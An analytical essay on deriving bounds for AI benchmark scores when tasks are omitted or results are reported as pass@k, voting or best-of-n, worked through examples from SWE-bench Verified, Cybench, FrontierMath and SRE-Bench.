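OpenAI's launch post for GPT-4.1, *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*, reports a score of 54.6% on SWE-bench Verified with 23 of the 500 tasks left out. It also gives the lower bound, 52.1%, which counts the missing tasks as failures. Counting them as successes gives an upper bound of 56.7%, which OpenAI doesn't report.

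The general theory behind these bounds is called partial identification, and the economist Charles Manski did much to develop it. Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, considers a population in which some people's outcomes are missing. With tasks in place of people, the calculation starts from

$$P(\text{solved}) = P(\text{solved}\mid\text{run})\,P(\text{run}) + P(\text{solved}\mid\text{omitted})\,P(\text{omitted})$$

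A published score and a task count give every term on the right except $P(\text{solved}\mid\text{omitted})$, which could be anything from 0 to 1. Setting it to 0 and then to 1 gives the bounds above.

Researchers traditionally dealt with missing data by adding assumptions until only one answer was left. Manski first asks what the data imply without any assumptions, then how much each assumption narrows the range of possible answers. Stronger assumptions can narrow the range further but make the conclusion less credible, a tradeoff he calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility."

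People who compare a score on part of a benchmark directly with a score on all of it are already making a strong assumption, namely that the model would have done equally well on the missing tasks. The published score can't disprove this, because it contains no information about those tasks. If $q$ is the model's score on the missing tasks, the error from making the assumption is easy to calculate:

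$$F - s = \frac{N-m}{N}\,(q-s)$$

With 23 of 500 tasks missing, $q$ would have to differ from $s$ by about 22 points to move the full score by one point.

### Two models on the same tasks

If two models ran on the same $m$ tasks, the gap between their full scores is

$$F_A - F_B = \frac{m}{N}(s_A-s_B) \;\pm\; \frac{N-m}{N}$$

The first model is certain to lead on the full benchmark if the number of tasks it solved beyond the second model's total is greater than the number of missing tasks. OpenAI ran 477 tasks and left out 23, so the lead on those 477 must be more than 23/477, or 4.8 percentage points.

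In August 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) listed GPT-5 at 74.9%, GPT-5 mini at 71.0% and the older o3 at 69.1%, all with the same 23 tasks left out. GPT-5 led o3 by 5.8 points, so its lead on the full set would be between 0.9 and 10.1 points. OpenAI gave GPT-5 but not o3 a short prompt to verify its solutions thoroughly, but says the same prompt didn't help o3.

GPT-5's lead over GPT-5 mini was only 3.9 points, so its lead on the full set could be anywhere from −0.9 to 8.3 points. But GPT-5 mini would score higher only if it solved at least 19 more of the 23 missing tasks than GPT-5 did, which is very unlikely because models tend to fail the same tasks.

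Public results support this. Stanford AIMS Lab's *SWE-bench Verified* collects the results of 134 systems on each of the 500 tasks. The lab fitted a simple statistical model that gives each system one ability value and each task one difficulty value, then tested it on results held back from the fitting. Given a random success and a random failure, the model assigned the higher probability to the success about 94% of the time.

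### Two models on different tasks

When the models ran on different subsets, the analyst has to calculate each model's bounds separately. The smallest possible lead for model A is its lower bound minus B's upper bound, and the largest is its upper bound minus B's lower bound:

$$\frac{m_As_A-m_Bs_B-(N-m_B)}{N} \;\le\; F_A-F_B \;\le\; \frac{m_As_A+(N-m_A)-m_Bs_B}{N}$$

For example, OpenAI reported 68.1% for o4-mini on its 477 tasks, while Anthropic reported 63.7% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489, according to Papernotes' *Claude 3.5/3.7 Sonnet*. o4-mini leads by 4.4 points on these scores. On all 500 tasks, its lead could be anywhere from 0.5 to 7.3 points, so it would still rank higher.

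This case is harder because errors no longer tend to cancel out. If two models skip the same difficult tasks, both scores rise and the gap between them changes little. If only one model skips them, only its score rises, even if both would have done equally badly on those tasks.

A better solution is to compare the models on the tasks they share. In this example, the two sets have between 466 and 477 tasks in common, depending on how many of the omitted tasks are the same. The analyst can calculate both scores on the shared tasks if the developers list their omissions and publish results for each task. OpenAI named its 23 omitted tasks, so anyone can calculate exact scores, rather than bounds, for the 134 systems in the Stanford collection on the other 477.

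### GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1

Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.1* (2025), published two days before GPT-5's release, reported that the model scored 74.5% on all 500 tasks. Anthropic pointed out that OpenAI's scores covered only 477. The newsletter article *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* nevertheless ranked GPT-5 first by comparing its 74.9% with Opus 4.1's 74.5%.

The published scores don't justify either ranking. GPT-5's score on the full set could be anywhere from 71.5% to 76.1%, a range that includes Opus 4.1's 74.5%. To match Opus 4.1, GPT-5 would have to solve about 66% of the missing tasks. Converting Opus 4.1's score to OpenAI's 477 tasks doesn't settle the ranking either, since that score could be anywhere from 73.3% to 78.1%. Sampling noise, which a later section covers, adds more uncertainty.

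OpenAI later ran the missing tasks. In September 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) explained that some tasks hadn't worked on its infrastructure and that it had fixed the problem. The Decoder's *OpenAI releases GPT-5 Codex designed for bug fixes and code generation* reported at the time that GPT-5's new score was 72.8%. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.1 for developers* (2025) gives the same figure and labels it as covering all 500 problems. This score falls within the bounds and is 1.7 points below Opus 4.1's.

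If nothing else had changed, GPT-5 would have solved only about 29% of the restored tasks, or six or seven of the 23. But other parts of the setup may have changed. OpenAI says that all models in the November table edited code through a tool using JSON, a standard data format, and it doesn't mention the August prompt about verifying solutions. The tool probably didn't cause the 2.1-point drop, because OpenAI had found that GPT-5 scored about the same with JSON tools as with a newer kind, but a change in the prompt could have. If GPT-5 did as well on the restored tasks as on the others, the whole drop came from the setup or from chance.

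### Why developers stopped using the benchmark

SWE-bench Verified is now a poor way to compare the best models, even on the full set of tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) announced that the company had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended that others do the same.

OpenAI's first reason was faulty tasks. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs and found serious problems in 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests required a particular function name that the task description never mentioned, and others checked for features it didn't specify. The second reason was contamination, meaning that models had seen the answers during training. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of the original fixes or task descriptions.

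Other developers didn't immediately stop reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. There's AI For That's *SWE-bench Verified* lists scores from April and May 2026, including 87.6% for Claude Opus 4.7, or 438 of the 500 tasks. OpenAI found 82 of the tasks faulty, which leaves 418, so Opus 4.7 must have passed at least 20 of the faulty ones. It may have guessed what the tests required or remembered the answers. Either way, the last few points on this benchmark are weak evidence of programming ability.

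### Narrowing the bounds with evidence

Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that Epoch leaves out 16 of the benchmark's 500 tasks because they don't run reliably on its infrastructure. Some have tests that need network access, for instance, and others need conflicting software versions. If a model scores 60% on the other 484 tasks, its score on all 500 would be between 58.1% (if it failed all 16) and 61.3% (if it solved all 16), an interval 3.2 points wide.

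Epoch AI then looked at a public set of runs in which models had attempted all 500 tasks. Together, the runs had solved 11 of the 16 missing tasks. Assuming the other five are impossible lowers the upper bound in this example from 61.3% to 60.3%, but a stronger model might solve some of them. The lower bound stays the same, because the model being scored could still fail tasks that another model solved.

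According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 Mini scored 59.9% on the public leaderboard and would have scored 59.8% without the 16 tasks. Epoch AI seems to have swapped the two figures, since a single run fits them only the other way around, with 299 of 500 tasks solved (59.8%) and 290 of 484 (59.9%). If so, GPT-5 Mini solved nine of the 16 missing tasks (56%), close to its 59.9% on the rest.

The same approach can produce an estimate for a model that never attempted the missing tasks:

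1. Find public results for other systems on every task, including the missing ones.
2. Use them to estimate the difficulty of each task.
3. Estimate the new model's ability from its score on the tasks it did attempt.
4. Calculate its chance of solving each missing task, and average these chances to get $q$.
5. Put $q$ into the formula for $F-s$, and publish the worst-case bounds next to the estimate.

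In the statistical model the Stanford lab used, a system with ability $\theta$ solves a task of difficulty $z$ with probability $1/(1+e^{-(\theta-z)})$. If ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. The estimate for the missing tasks will be wrong if the new system is unusually strong or weak on them, or has memorized their answers.

### Why a task is missing

Knowing why a task was left out can also help narrow the bounds. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (Jiang and Ding, 2018) tightens worst-case bounds on HIV prevalence in Malawi by distinguishing types of missing data. Three common reasons for leaving out benchmark tasks are infrastructure trouble, suspected leakage and difficulty. The table shows how each would affect the range for GPT-5's 74.9% on 477 tasks. OpenAI cited infrastructure, so the last two rows are hypothetical.

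| Reason for leaving tasks out | Assumption about the missing tasks | Range for the full score |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | None | 71.5–76.1% |
| Infrastructure | Score within 20 points of the rest | 74.0–75.8% |
| Suspected leakage | Score no lower than on the rest | 74.9–76.1% |
| Difficulty | Score no higher than on the rest | 71.5–74.9% |

Infrastructure problems have no obvious connection to whether a model can solve a task, so a reasonable first guess is that the model would score about the same on the missing tasks as on the rest. Epoch AI's figures for GPT-5 Mini support this guess. But GPT-5's later score of 72.8% is outside the range in the table, so either the tasks OpenAI left out were unusually hard or the setup changed. OpenAI didn't choose those tasks to suit GPT-5, because it had already published the same list of 23 with GPT-4.1.

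The guess is less safe when the failures depend on the model. A difficult problem takes longer to answer, which makes a timeout more likely. When Epoch AI tested xAI's Grok 4 on the original FrontierMath Tier 4, network errors and timeouts affected eight of the 48 problems. Epoch sent these straight to grading, which usually meant they counted as wrong. Grok 4's published score was 2%, or one problem. If it had solved all eight, its score could have been as high as 19%. Readers can't see this uncertainty in the published score because it is still out of 48, so no task appears to be missing.

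If a developer dropped tasks because of **suspected leakage**, meaning the model may have seen the answers, the analyst should remove the same tasks from the other model's score rather than restore them. Restoring them would usually make the score a worse measure of ability, because the model may have an unfair advantage on those tasks.

Removing suspect tasks can raise a score or lower it. Dropping the 28 original Tier 4 problems that OpenAI could see would have raised GPT-5.4 Pro's score from 37.5% to 55%. On the easier Tiers 1–3, dropping the problems whose solutions OpenAI had would have lowered its score from 50% to 42%. According to Epoch AI, neither gap between the dropped and remaining problems was statistically significant, so these results don't show whether access to the problems helped.

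**Difficulty** is the most misleading reason for leaving tasks out, because dropping hard tasks almost always raises the score. According to OpenAI, human reviewers judged that 45 of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified would take an engineer more than an hour. If a developer dropped those 45 and reported 90% on the rest, the full score could be anywhere from 81.9%, if the model solved none of them, to 90.9%, if it solved them all. If it solved at most half, the full score would be at most 86.4%.

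Removing tasks for a good reason can still favor some models if the selection depends on their results. OpenAI found its 82 faulty tasks by examining those that o3 had trouble with. Dropping them would raise o3's score, along with the scores of other models that fail the same tasks. The 362 tasks outside OpenAI's audit may also have faults, including some that hurt other models more than o3.

### Cybench

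A few missing tasks can matter a lot on a small benchmark. According to the *Cybench* digest, Anthropic leaves out five of the 40 challenges because of infrastructure constraints. The interval between the score if the model failed all five and the score if it solved them all is therefore 12.5 points wide.

| Model | Score on 35 challenges | Possible score on all 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89% | 77.9–90.4% |
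| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96% | 84.0–96.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 87.5–100% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100% | 87.5–100% |

All four ranges overlap. But to match Opus 4.6 on the full set, Opus 4.5 would have to solve almost four more of the five missing tasks than Opus 4.6 does, which is about as unlikely as GPT-5 mini overtaking GPT-5.

Anthropic considers the benchmark saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish between the best models. This is clearly true of the 35 challenges, but the digest doesn't identify the other five. The benchmark's page, *Cybench*, reports that the first human team to solve each challenge took anywhere from two minutes to almost 25 hours. If the missing five are among the hardest, they might still distinguish between models that score 100% on the rest.

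The bounds are tight enough to measure progress over several years. In the original 2024 tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest score without step-by-step guidance, solving 17.5% of the 40 challenges. Even if Mythos Preview failed all five missing challenges, it would score 87.5%, a gain of 70 percentage points. The harness and the number of attempts also changed between these tests, so better models may not account for the whole gain.

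### When the tasks themselves change

These bounds work only if the remaining tasks stay the same. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. The corrected version, released in June, addressed errors in 42% of the benchmark's problems. On Tier 4, Epoch AI removed seven problems and corrected 12, leaving 41 of the original 48 private problems.

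An old result on a corrected problem is no longer useful, because the model answered a different question or the grader compared its answer with the wrong solution. The analyst should therefore treat the results on the 12 corrected problems as missing, along with those on any problems Epoch AI added. Epoch AI added none to Tier 4, so the new score depends on 29 unchanged problems and 12 with unknown results.

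GPT-5.5 scored 35% on the original Tier 4, or 17 of the 48 problems, and 72.5% on the corrected version. This makes it a good test of whether the removals and corrections could account for the whole rise.

The most favorable case is easy to construct:

1. GPT-5.5 had failed all seven removed problems. Removing them leaves 17 solved out of 41, or 41.5%.
2. It had also failed all 12 corrected problems, and now solves every one. This gives 29 out of 41, or 70.7%.
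3. Its results on the other 29 problems stay the same.

The maximum is therefore 70.7%, slightly below the published 72.5%. If GPT-5.5's new score covers all 41 problems, the revision can't explain the entire rise, and GPT-5.5 must have done better on some of the unchanged problems too.

The one exception is if a problem went unscored, because 72.5% also fits 29 out of 40. The revision could then be just enough to explain the rise, but only if every step above went in GPT-5.5's favor and the unscored problem was one it had failed before. The calculation also assumes that all 12 corrected problems were private. If one was among the two public problems, the maximum would be 28 solved problems, too few for the revision to explain the rise.

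The first step is fairly plausible, because a model that solves a faulty problem correctly will often be marked wrong. Epoch AI found that several models had correctly answered one of its public problems as written, but not as its author intended. The second step is much less plausible. When Epoch AI reran models on the Tier 4 problem it corrected in January 2026, only GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.2 at high effort solved it.

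A more realistic estimate assumes that GPT-5.5 solved the corrected problems at the same rate as the unchanged ones. If all 17 of its original successes were on unchanged problems, that rate is 17 out of 29, or 59%. It would then have solved about seven of the 12 corrected problems, for a total of 24 out of 41. On this estimate, the revision raised its score from 35% to about 59%, and the remaining 14 points came from something else.

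The rest could come from a different effort level, harness or token limit, or from chance. A model can get different results when it attempts the same problems again. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro on the original problems, one in the web app and one in Epoch AI's usual harness. Each run solved six problems, with only four in common.

To separate these causes, the analyst would need GPT-5.5's results on each problem in both versions. The analyst could then use the 29 unchanged problems to measure the effect of the new run or setup, and the 12 corrected ones to measure the effect of the corrections. Without those results, scores from the two versions should go in separate columns, and the difference between them shouldn't count as model progress.

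## Converting many-attempt scores to single-attempt scores

Two scores on the same tasks aren't comparable if one developer gave its model several attempts at each task and the other allowed only one. Pass@k is never lower than pass@1, but the gap between them depends on how reliably the model solves the tasks it can solve. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie et al., 2025) illustrates this with two imaginary models. The first has a 50% chance of solving any task on each attempt. The second always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but with four attempts the first reaches 93.8% and the second stays at 50%.

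### The range that one score allows

Suppose a model solves task $i$ with probability $p_i$ on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. All $k$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p_i)^k$, so pass@k over $N$ tasks is

$$P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

The analyst knows $P$ and $k$, and wants pass@1, which is the average of the $p_i$, or $\bar p$.

Pass@1 can't exceed $P$, and the two are equal when the model solves each task either always or never.

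The lowest possible pass@1 occurs when all tasks are equally hard. As $p_i$ grows, the chance of at least one success rises steeply and then levels off, so retries help most when a model's ability is spread evenly. A model with the same average but a mixture of easy and hard tasks gains less. In symbols, $P \le 1-(1-\bar p)^k$, which is a case of Jensen's inequality. Rearranging it and adding the upper limit gives the identification interval:

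$$1-(1-P)^{1/k} \;\le\; \bar p \;\le\; P$$

These bounds are sharp, meaning that $P$ alone can't support a narrower range. The two imaginary models sit at opposite ends of it.

Independence fails when a later attempt can draw on an earlier one. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) excludes such methods, including self-reflection and code repair guided by test results. For these methods, the analyst can only bound the average success rate by counting. Each task counted as solved had at least one success in $k$ attempts, so the average success rate over all attempts is at least $P/k$. The average would be this low if, for example, the harness made the model try a different strategy each time and only one ever worked.

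Even $P/k$ is a lower bound only on the average score of the $k$ attempts. If the model learns from its failures, its first attempt could fail on every task.

### Testing the bounds on SRE-Bench

OpenAI published both many-attempt and single-attempt scores for SRE-Bench, the reverse-engineering test, which allows a direct check of the conversion. The benchmark's paper, *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues, 2026), adds a third model. It reports four attempts at each of 262 tasks, which confirms the run count inferred tentatively from the percentages.

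| Model | Pass@4 | Floor for any attempts | Floor for independent attempts | Actual pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.2% | 24.8% | 70.1% | 88.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98.1% | 24.5% | 62.9% | 82.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.7% | 17.2% | 25.2% | 55.9% |

All three pass@1 scores fall inside their ranges. But assuming equal difficulty and reporting the independent floor as an estimate would understate Astra's score by 18 points, Opus 5.5's by 19 and Sol's by 31.

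The error arose because the tasks were not equally hard for Sol. It solved 180 tasks at least once and succeeded in 81% of its attempts on them. If all tasks had been equally hard, that figure would have been only about 37%. Sol's failures were concentrated in 82 other tasks, which it never solved despite retries.

The same thing happens on other benchmarks. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, studied repeated attempts at 128 mathematics problems. On each problem, the chance that every attempt failed fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula for a single task predicts. The average chance across problems fell much more slowly because a few of the problems were very hard.

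When the many-attempt score is near 100%, a single task can change the independent floor substantially. Astra left two tasks unsolved. With one unsolved task its floor would have been 75%, and with none it would have been 100%, even though a model can solve every task within four attempts without succeeding on every attempt. When no tasks are unsolved, a cautious analyst can use the rule of three, which sets an upper bound of $3/N$ on the true failure rate at 95% confidence. For 262 tasks that bound is 1.1%, which gives a floor of 67%.

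The ranges are sometimes enough to rank two models. OpenAI's table lists Claude Opus 5 at 12.5% on SRE-Bench, below the 17.2% lower bound on Sol's pass@1. If OpenAI had published only Sol's pass@4, an analyst could still have concluded that Sol's pass@1 was higher than the figure for Opus 5.

The two figures still aren't comparable. Spence and colleagues report the same 12.5% for Opus 5 in a public test with safeguards on and limits of 500 steps and six hours. Sol solved 31.5% of its gradable tasks in that test. Its 55.9% comes from a separate test without safeguards or budget limits. Sol leads by 19 points in the shared setup and by 43 in OpenAI's table.

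The bounds would not have revealed this problem, because 31.5% also lies between 25.2% and 68.7%. Both scores must come from the same setup, including the effort level: Spence and colleagues measured Sol's pass@1 at 5.8% on medium effort and 55.8% on max. (OpenAI's 55.9% differs from the second figure by one successful attempt out of 1,048.)

### Exact answers from attempt counts

If the developer publishes how often the model solved each task, the analyst doesn't need a range. The standard formula for this comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, a 2021 paper by Mark Chen and colleagues at OpenAI. With $n$ attempts at each task and $c_i$ successes on task $i$, it estimates pass@k as

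$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-\frac{\binom{n-c_i}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

The fraction is the share of all groups of $k$ attempts that contain no success, so the formula generalizes the arithmetic example's averaging from pairs to groups of any size.

Chen's formula gives an unbiased estimate of pass@k, provided each task has at least $k$ attempts. Putting each task's observed success rate into the formula for independent attempts gives estimates that are too low on average. For a task solved once in four attempts, that method gives a pass@2 of 0.44, while Chen's formula gives 0.5. For $k=1$, Chen's formula reduces to the plain success rate, so the counts behind any pass@k score also give pass@1.

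Partial counts can help a great deal. Some developers publish pass^k, the share of tasks on which all $k$ attempts succeed. If that share is $Q$, then the remaining $P-Q$ of the tasks had between one and $k-1$ successes each, so

$$Q+\frac{P-Q}{k} \;\le\; \bar p \;\le\; P-\frac{P-Q}{k}$$

This holds for the observed scores whether or not the attempts were independent. Spence and colleagues report that 69 of Astra's tasks had both successful and failed attempts. Astra failed every attempt at two others, which leaves 191 that it solved on every attempt. Its pass@1 must therefore be between 79.5% and 92.7%. Without the count of 69, and without assuming independence, the range would be 24.8% to 99.2%.

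They also give the total number of failures, 126 out of 1,048 attempts, which leads to exactly 88.0%.

### The beta model of task difficulty

An analyst who has only pass@k and wants a single estimate must assume something about how difficulty varies. The usual choice is a beta distribution, which describes the spread of the $p_i$ with two positive parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Under this model,

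$$\text{pass@1}=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}, \qquad \text{pass@}k = 1-\prod_{j=0}^{k-1}\frac{\beta+j}{\alpha+\beta+j}$$

A published pass@k gives one equation for the beta distribution's two unknowns, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The sum $\alpha+\beta$ determines how much the model's success rate varies across tasks. If the sum is close to zero, the model solves nearly every task either always or never, and pass@1 is close to the top of the range. If the sum is very large, all tasks are about equally hard, and pass@1 is close to the bottom. Every value in between fits some beta distribution, so assuming a beta distribution doesn't narrow the range until the analyst has a value for the sum.

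That value can come from another model whose pass@1 and pass@4 are both known. Sol's two scores give an $\alpha$ of about 0.23 and a $\beta$ of about 0.18, which sum to about 0.4. The table shows the results of using each SRE-Bench model's sum for the others.

| Source of the sum | Sum | Estimate for Astra | Estimate for Opus 5.5 | Estimate for Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sol | 0.4 | 98.5% | 96.5% | |
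| Astra | 3.7 | | 80.3% | 33.4% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.2 | 89.5% | | 34.4% |
| Actual pass@1 | | 88.0% | 82.1% | 55.9% |

A conversion based on either Astra or Opus 5.5 estimates the other's single-attempt score to within two points. A conversion based on Sol overestimates Astra's score by 10.5 points, and one based on Astra underestimates Sol's by more than 22 points. An analyst relying only on Sol's conversion would have concluded that Astra almost never fails on a first attempt, when it actually fails on about one in eight.

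The likely reason is that difficulty varies more across SRE-Bench's tasks for Sol than for Astra. Nearly half of the tasks use programs with added protection against analysis. In the public test, with other features of the programs held fixed, protection lowered Sol's average score from 4.69 to 2.50 out of six, but lowered Astra's by only 0.10.

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) points out that a task's success probability depends on the agent as well as the task. A benchmark's difficulty curve can therefore differ between agents, so analysts can't look it up once and reuse it for all of them.

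Models of similar overall strength can have different curves too. Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-rebench January 2026 (test)*, a page that collects benchmark results, lists a pass@5 of 58.3% for each of Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, but single-attempt scores of 43.8%, 46.7% and 51.7% respectively. All of the page's scores are consistent with five attempts at each of 48 tasks, so each model seems to have solved 28 tasks at least once, with 105, 112 and 124 successful attempts respectively.

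These three models have the same pass@5, so any formula that uses only pass@5 must give them the same pass@1 and will be wrong by about four points or more for at least one of them. The order of models can also reverse between the two measures. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a higher pass@5 than GPT-5.2 (60.4%) but a lower single-attempt score (47.1%).

### How well beta fits work with better data

Researchers have tested beta models, but with much more data than a launch post provides. They usually have success counts for every task and want to predict the score for more attempts than they ran.

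Kazdan and colleagues fitted a beta model to such counts and compared its forecasts with results from 10,000 attempts per problem. The model performed at least as well as the older methods in every test. One of those methods extends a straight line on a logarithmic chart, which can give inaccurate forecasts because the trend over the first few attempts may not continue.

Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita fitted mixtures of up to four beta distributions in *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026). From five attempts per task, they estimated pass^60 and the average of pass@1 through pass@60. Their mean error was 1.4 points on a set of 3,600 science questions and 4.8 to 6.6 points on smaller mathematics sets. Using each task's raw success rate gave errors of 13 to 15 points. When they had at least as many attempts as the target score required, calculating the score directly was more accurate than using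 the mixture, and they recommend doing so.

*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) proves that success counts from $n$ attempts per task determine pass@k for every $k$ up to $n$, but generally not for larger $k$, however many tasks the benchmark has. For Llama 3 8B on a mathematics test, even knowing the exact distribution of success counts in 16 attempts would only narrow pass@1,000 to between 83.2% and 99.9%.

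They also fitted beta models to the counts expected from 64 attempts and predicted pass@1,000 in four cases. On a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the fit understated the remaining failures by a factor of more than 85, but failures were so rare that the error in pass@1,000 was only about 0.2 points. The largest error in points was on a programming test, where the fit predicted 27.7% and the reference value was 31.9%. That error of about four points matters more for comparing benchmark percentages, though a regulator worried about rare failures would care about the factor of 85.

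These studies support using beta models to extend detailed counts, but they give little support to fitting one to a single published average, which isn't enough to detect a bad choice of sum. Even with two scores, the shape is only approximate. The beta distribution that matches both of Astra's scores predicts about 80 tasks with mixed results. The actual number was 69, although chance could explain the difference.

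### The hacking contests in OpenAI's older cards

OpenAI's older system cards report 12-attempt (pass@12) scores on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve a hidden string of text. The o1 card (OpenAI, 2024) covers o1 and o1-preview, and the o3 and o4-mini card (OpenAI, 2025) covers those two models. The table gives the range of possible pass@1 scores, assuming independent attempts, with the published pass@12 score as the top of each range.

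| Model | High school level | Collegiate level | Professional level |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 5.6–50% | 2.4–25% | 1.4–16% |
| o1 | 5.0–46% | 1.2–13% | 1.2–13% |
| o4-mini | 12.6–80% | 6.4–55% | 4.3–41% |
| o3 | 16.8–89% | 9.1–68% | 7.2–59% |

All four ranges overlap in every column, so the published scores don't prove that any of these models beats another on a single attempt. But o3 very probably has a higher pass@1 than o1 on professional challenges, where the published score rose from 13% to 59%. For their pass@1 to be equal, o1 would have to succeed on more than half of its attempts at the 13% of challenges it solved, and o3 would need the same low success rate on every challenge. Smaller differences, such as that between o1 and o1-preview, are much weaker evidence of a difference in pass@1.

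The ranges are wide because pass@12 contains little information about reliability. Dragoi and colleagues show that pass@k is a weighted average, over all possible success rates, of the share of tasks that a model solves at that rate or higher. The weights are equal for pass@1, but pass@12 puts 72% of the weight on success rates below 10%. A model that solves a challenge one time in five therefore gets almost as much credit as one that solves it every time.

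In the later card, OpenAI reports running 16 attempts per challenge and recording pass@12 "over the best set of rollouts". If it chose the best 12 of the 16 for each challenge, any single success would count, and the score would really be pass@16. Chen's formula, by contrast, would give a challenge solved once in 16 attempts only 0.75 points, because a quarter of the possible groups of 12 miss the success. Treating the score as pass@16 lowers the floor for o3 on professional challenges from 7.2% to 5.4%. The phrase could also mean the best of several test configurations, so the recording sheet should list both readings.

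Comparisons across cards also need care. OpenAI notes in the o1 card that its o1-preview results differ slightly from those it published earlier because it had changed its evaluation method.

Before converting any score, the analyst should check that its label is right. Another table in the o1 card reports "pass@10" on three laboratory-related tasks, such as finding the Ebola genome online. For a single task, pass@10 from ten attempts can only be 0% or 100%, but the table contains scores of 10%, 17%, 20% and 83%. The table's title describes them as success rates over ten runs, which explains the 10% and 20%. The 17% and 83% don't fit ten runs, but they fit one and five successes out of six. These figures are probably ordinary pass@1 scores with the wrong label, and applying the formula for ten attempts would make them far too low.

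### Best-of-n scores

A best-of-n score can't exceed pass@n, even with a perfect selector, so both floors still hold when the best-of-n score replaces $P$.

Using the best-of-n score as a ceiling on pass@1 assumes that the selector does at least as well as picking an answer at random. This is usually reasonable, but a selector that prefers long, confident answers could do worse than chance on some benchmarks.

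Astra's score depends on how one of its four answers is selected. Based on Astra's counts, choosing at random would score 88.0% on average, a perfect selector would score 99.2%, and a selector that picked a wrong answer whenever one was available would score 72.9%. Spence and colleagues didn't test a selector, and they describe choosing the right answer without the private grader as an open problem. A user therefore couldn't expect to score 99.2% by running Astra four times.

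If a developer publishes pass@1, best-of-n and pass@n together, the analyst can measure the selector's contribution. With $B$ for the best-of-n score, the share of the possible gain that it achieved is

$$\frac{B-\bar p}{P-\bar p}$$

The selector in the arithmetic example raised the score from 45% to 60% when 80% was possible, so it gained 15 of a possible 35 points, or 43%. The analyst could apply that share to a related model as a rough estimate, but only if both developers used the same kind of selector. A selector with access to the hidden tests is effectively a grader, so its score is pass@n.

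A best-of-n score of 80% implies a pass@1 of at least 33% if $n$ is 4, but only 2.5% if $n$ is 64. If the developer doesn't state $n$, the analyst can't calculate a useful lower bound for pass@1.

### Majority voting

A many-attempt score is usually a ceiling on pass@1, but a voting score is not, because voting can lower a score. If the most common answer to a question is wrong, the model may still have been right in up to half of its attempts. With a voting score of $X$, pass@1 could therefore be as high as $X + (1-X)/2$, or $(1+X)/2$.

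The floor on pass@1 depends on how the vote is decided. Dragoi and colleagues distinguish a rule that requires more than half of the answers to be correct from one that accepts the most common answer. Under the first rule, every solved task has a success rate above 50%, so pass@1 is at least $X/2$. A voting score of 80% then means a pass@1 between 40% and 90%, without assuming that attempts are independent. Under the second rule, a correct answer can win with only a few votes if the wrong answers all differ, so only the weaker floors for pass@n apply.

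Voting can also reverse a ranking. Suppose one model answers each task correctly 60% of the time, while another always solves 70% of the tasks and never solves the rest. The second has the higher pass@1. But if a task counts as solved when at least four of seven answers are correct, the first model scores 71% and the second still scores 70%. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) reports a reversal of this kind in tests on language tasks.

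The same paper derives sharp bounds on voting scores from two answers per question. The bounds require the average success rate and the share of questions on which both answers are correct. An analyst can calculate that share from published scores as twice pass@1 minus pass@2. If one developer publishes a voting score and the other publishes pass@1 and pass@2, the analyst can bound the second model's voting score and compare the two models under voting, instead of trying to estimate the first model's pass@1 from its voting score.

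### Parallel compute

Developers sometimes describe a score as using "parallel compute", which can refer to several procedures. If separate copies of the model each produce an answer and a selector picks one, the score is a best-of-n score. If the copies vote, the rules for voting apply. If they divide up the work or exchange findings, formulas based on separate attempts don't apply, because the copies together may solve tasks that no single copy could.

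The table lists the limits on the single-attempt score, given a published score $X$ from $n$ attempts or agents. The lowest values in the first three rows assume that attempts are independent. Without that assumption, these values fall to $X/n$.

| Published score | Lowest pass@1 | Highest pass@1 | Assumption behind the highest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@n | $1-(1-X)^{1/n}$ | $X$ | None |
| Best-of-n | $1-(1-X)^{1/n}$ | $X$ | The selector does at least as well as a random pick |
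| Vote for the most common answer | $1-(1-X)^{1/n}$ | $(1+X)/2$ | None |
| Vote requiring more than half | $X/2$ | $(1+X)/2$ | None |
| Agents working together | 0 | $X$ | The team does at least as well as one agent |

Claude Opus 4.6's team of agents, for example, scored 86.57% on BrowseComp. If that were the only published score, the single agent's score could be anywhere from zero to 86.57%. Anthropic also published the single agent's score, so readers don't need to convert the team's. When a developer publishes only the team's score, the recording sheet should list pass@1 as unknown, with the team's score as a probable upper limit.

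## Calibrating against outside reruns

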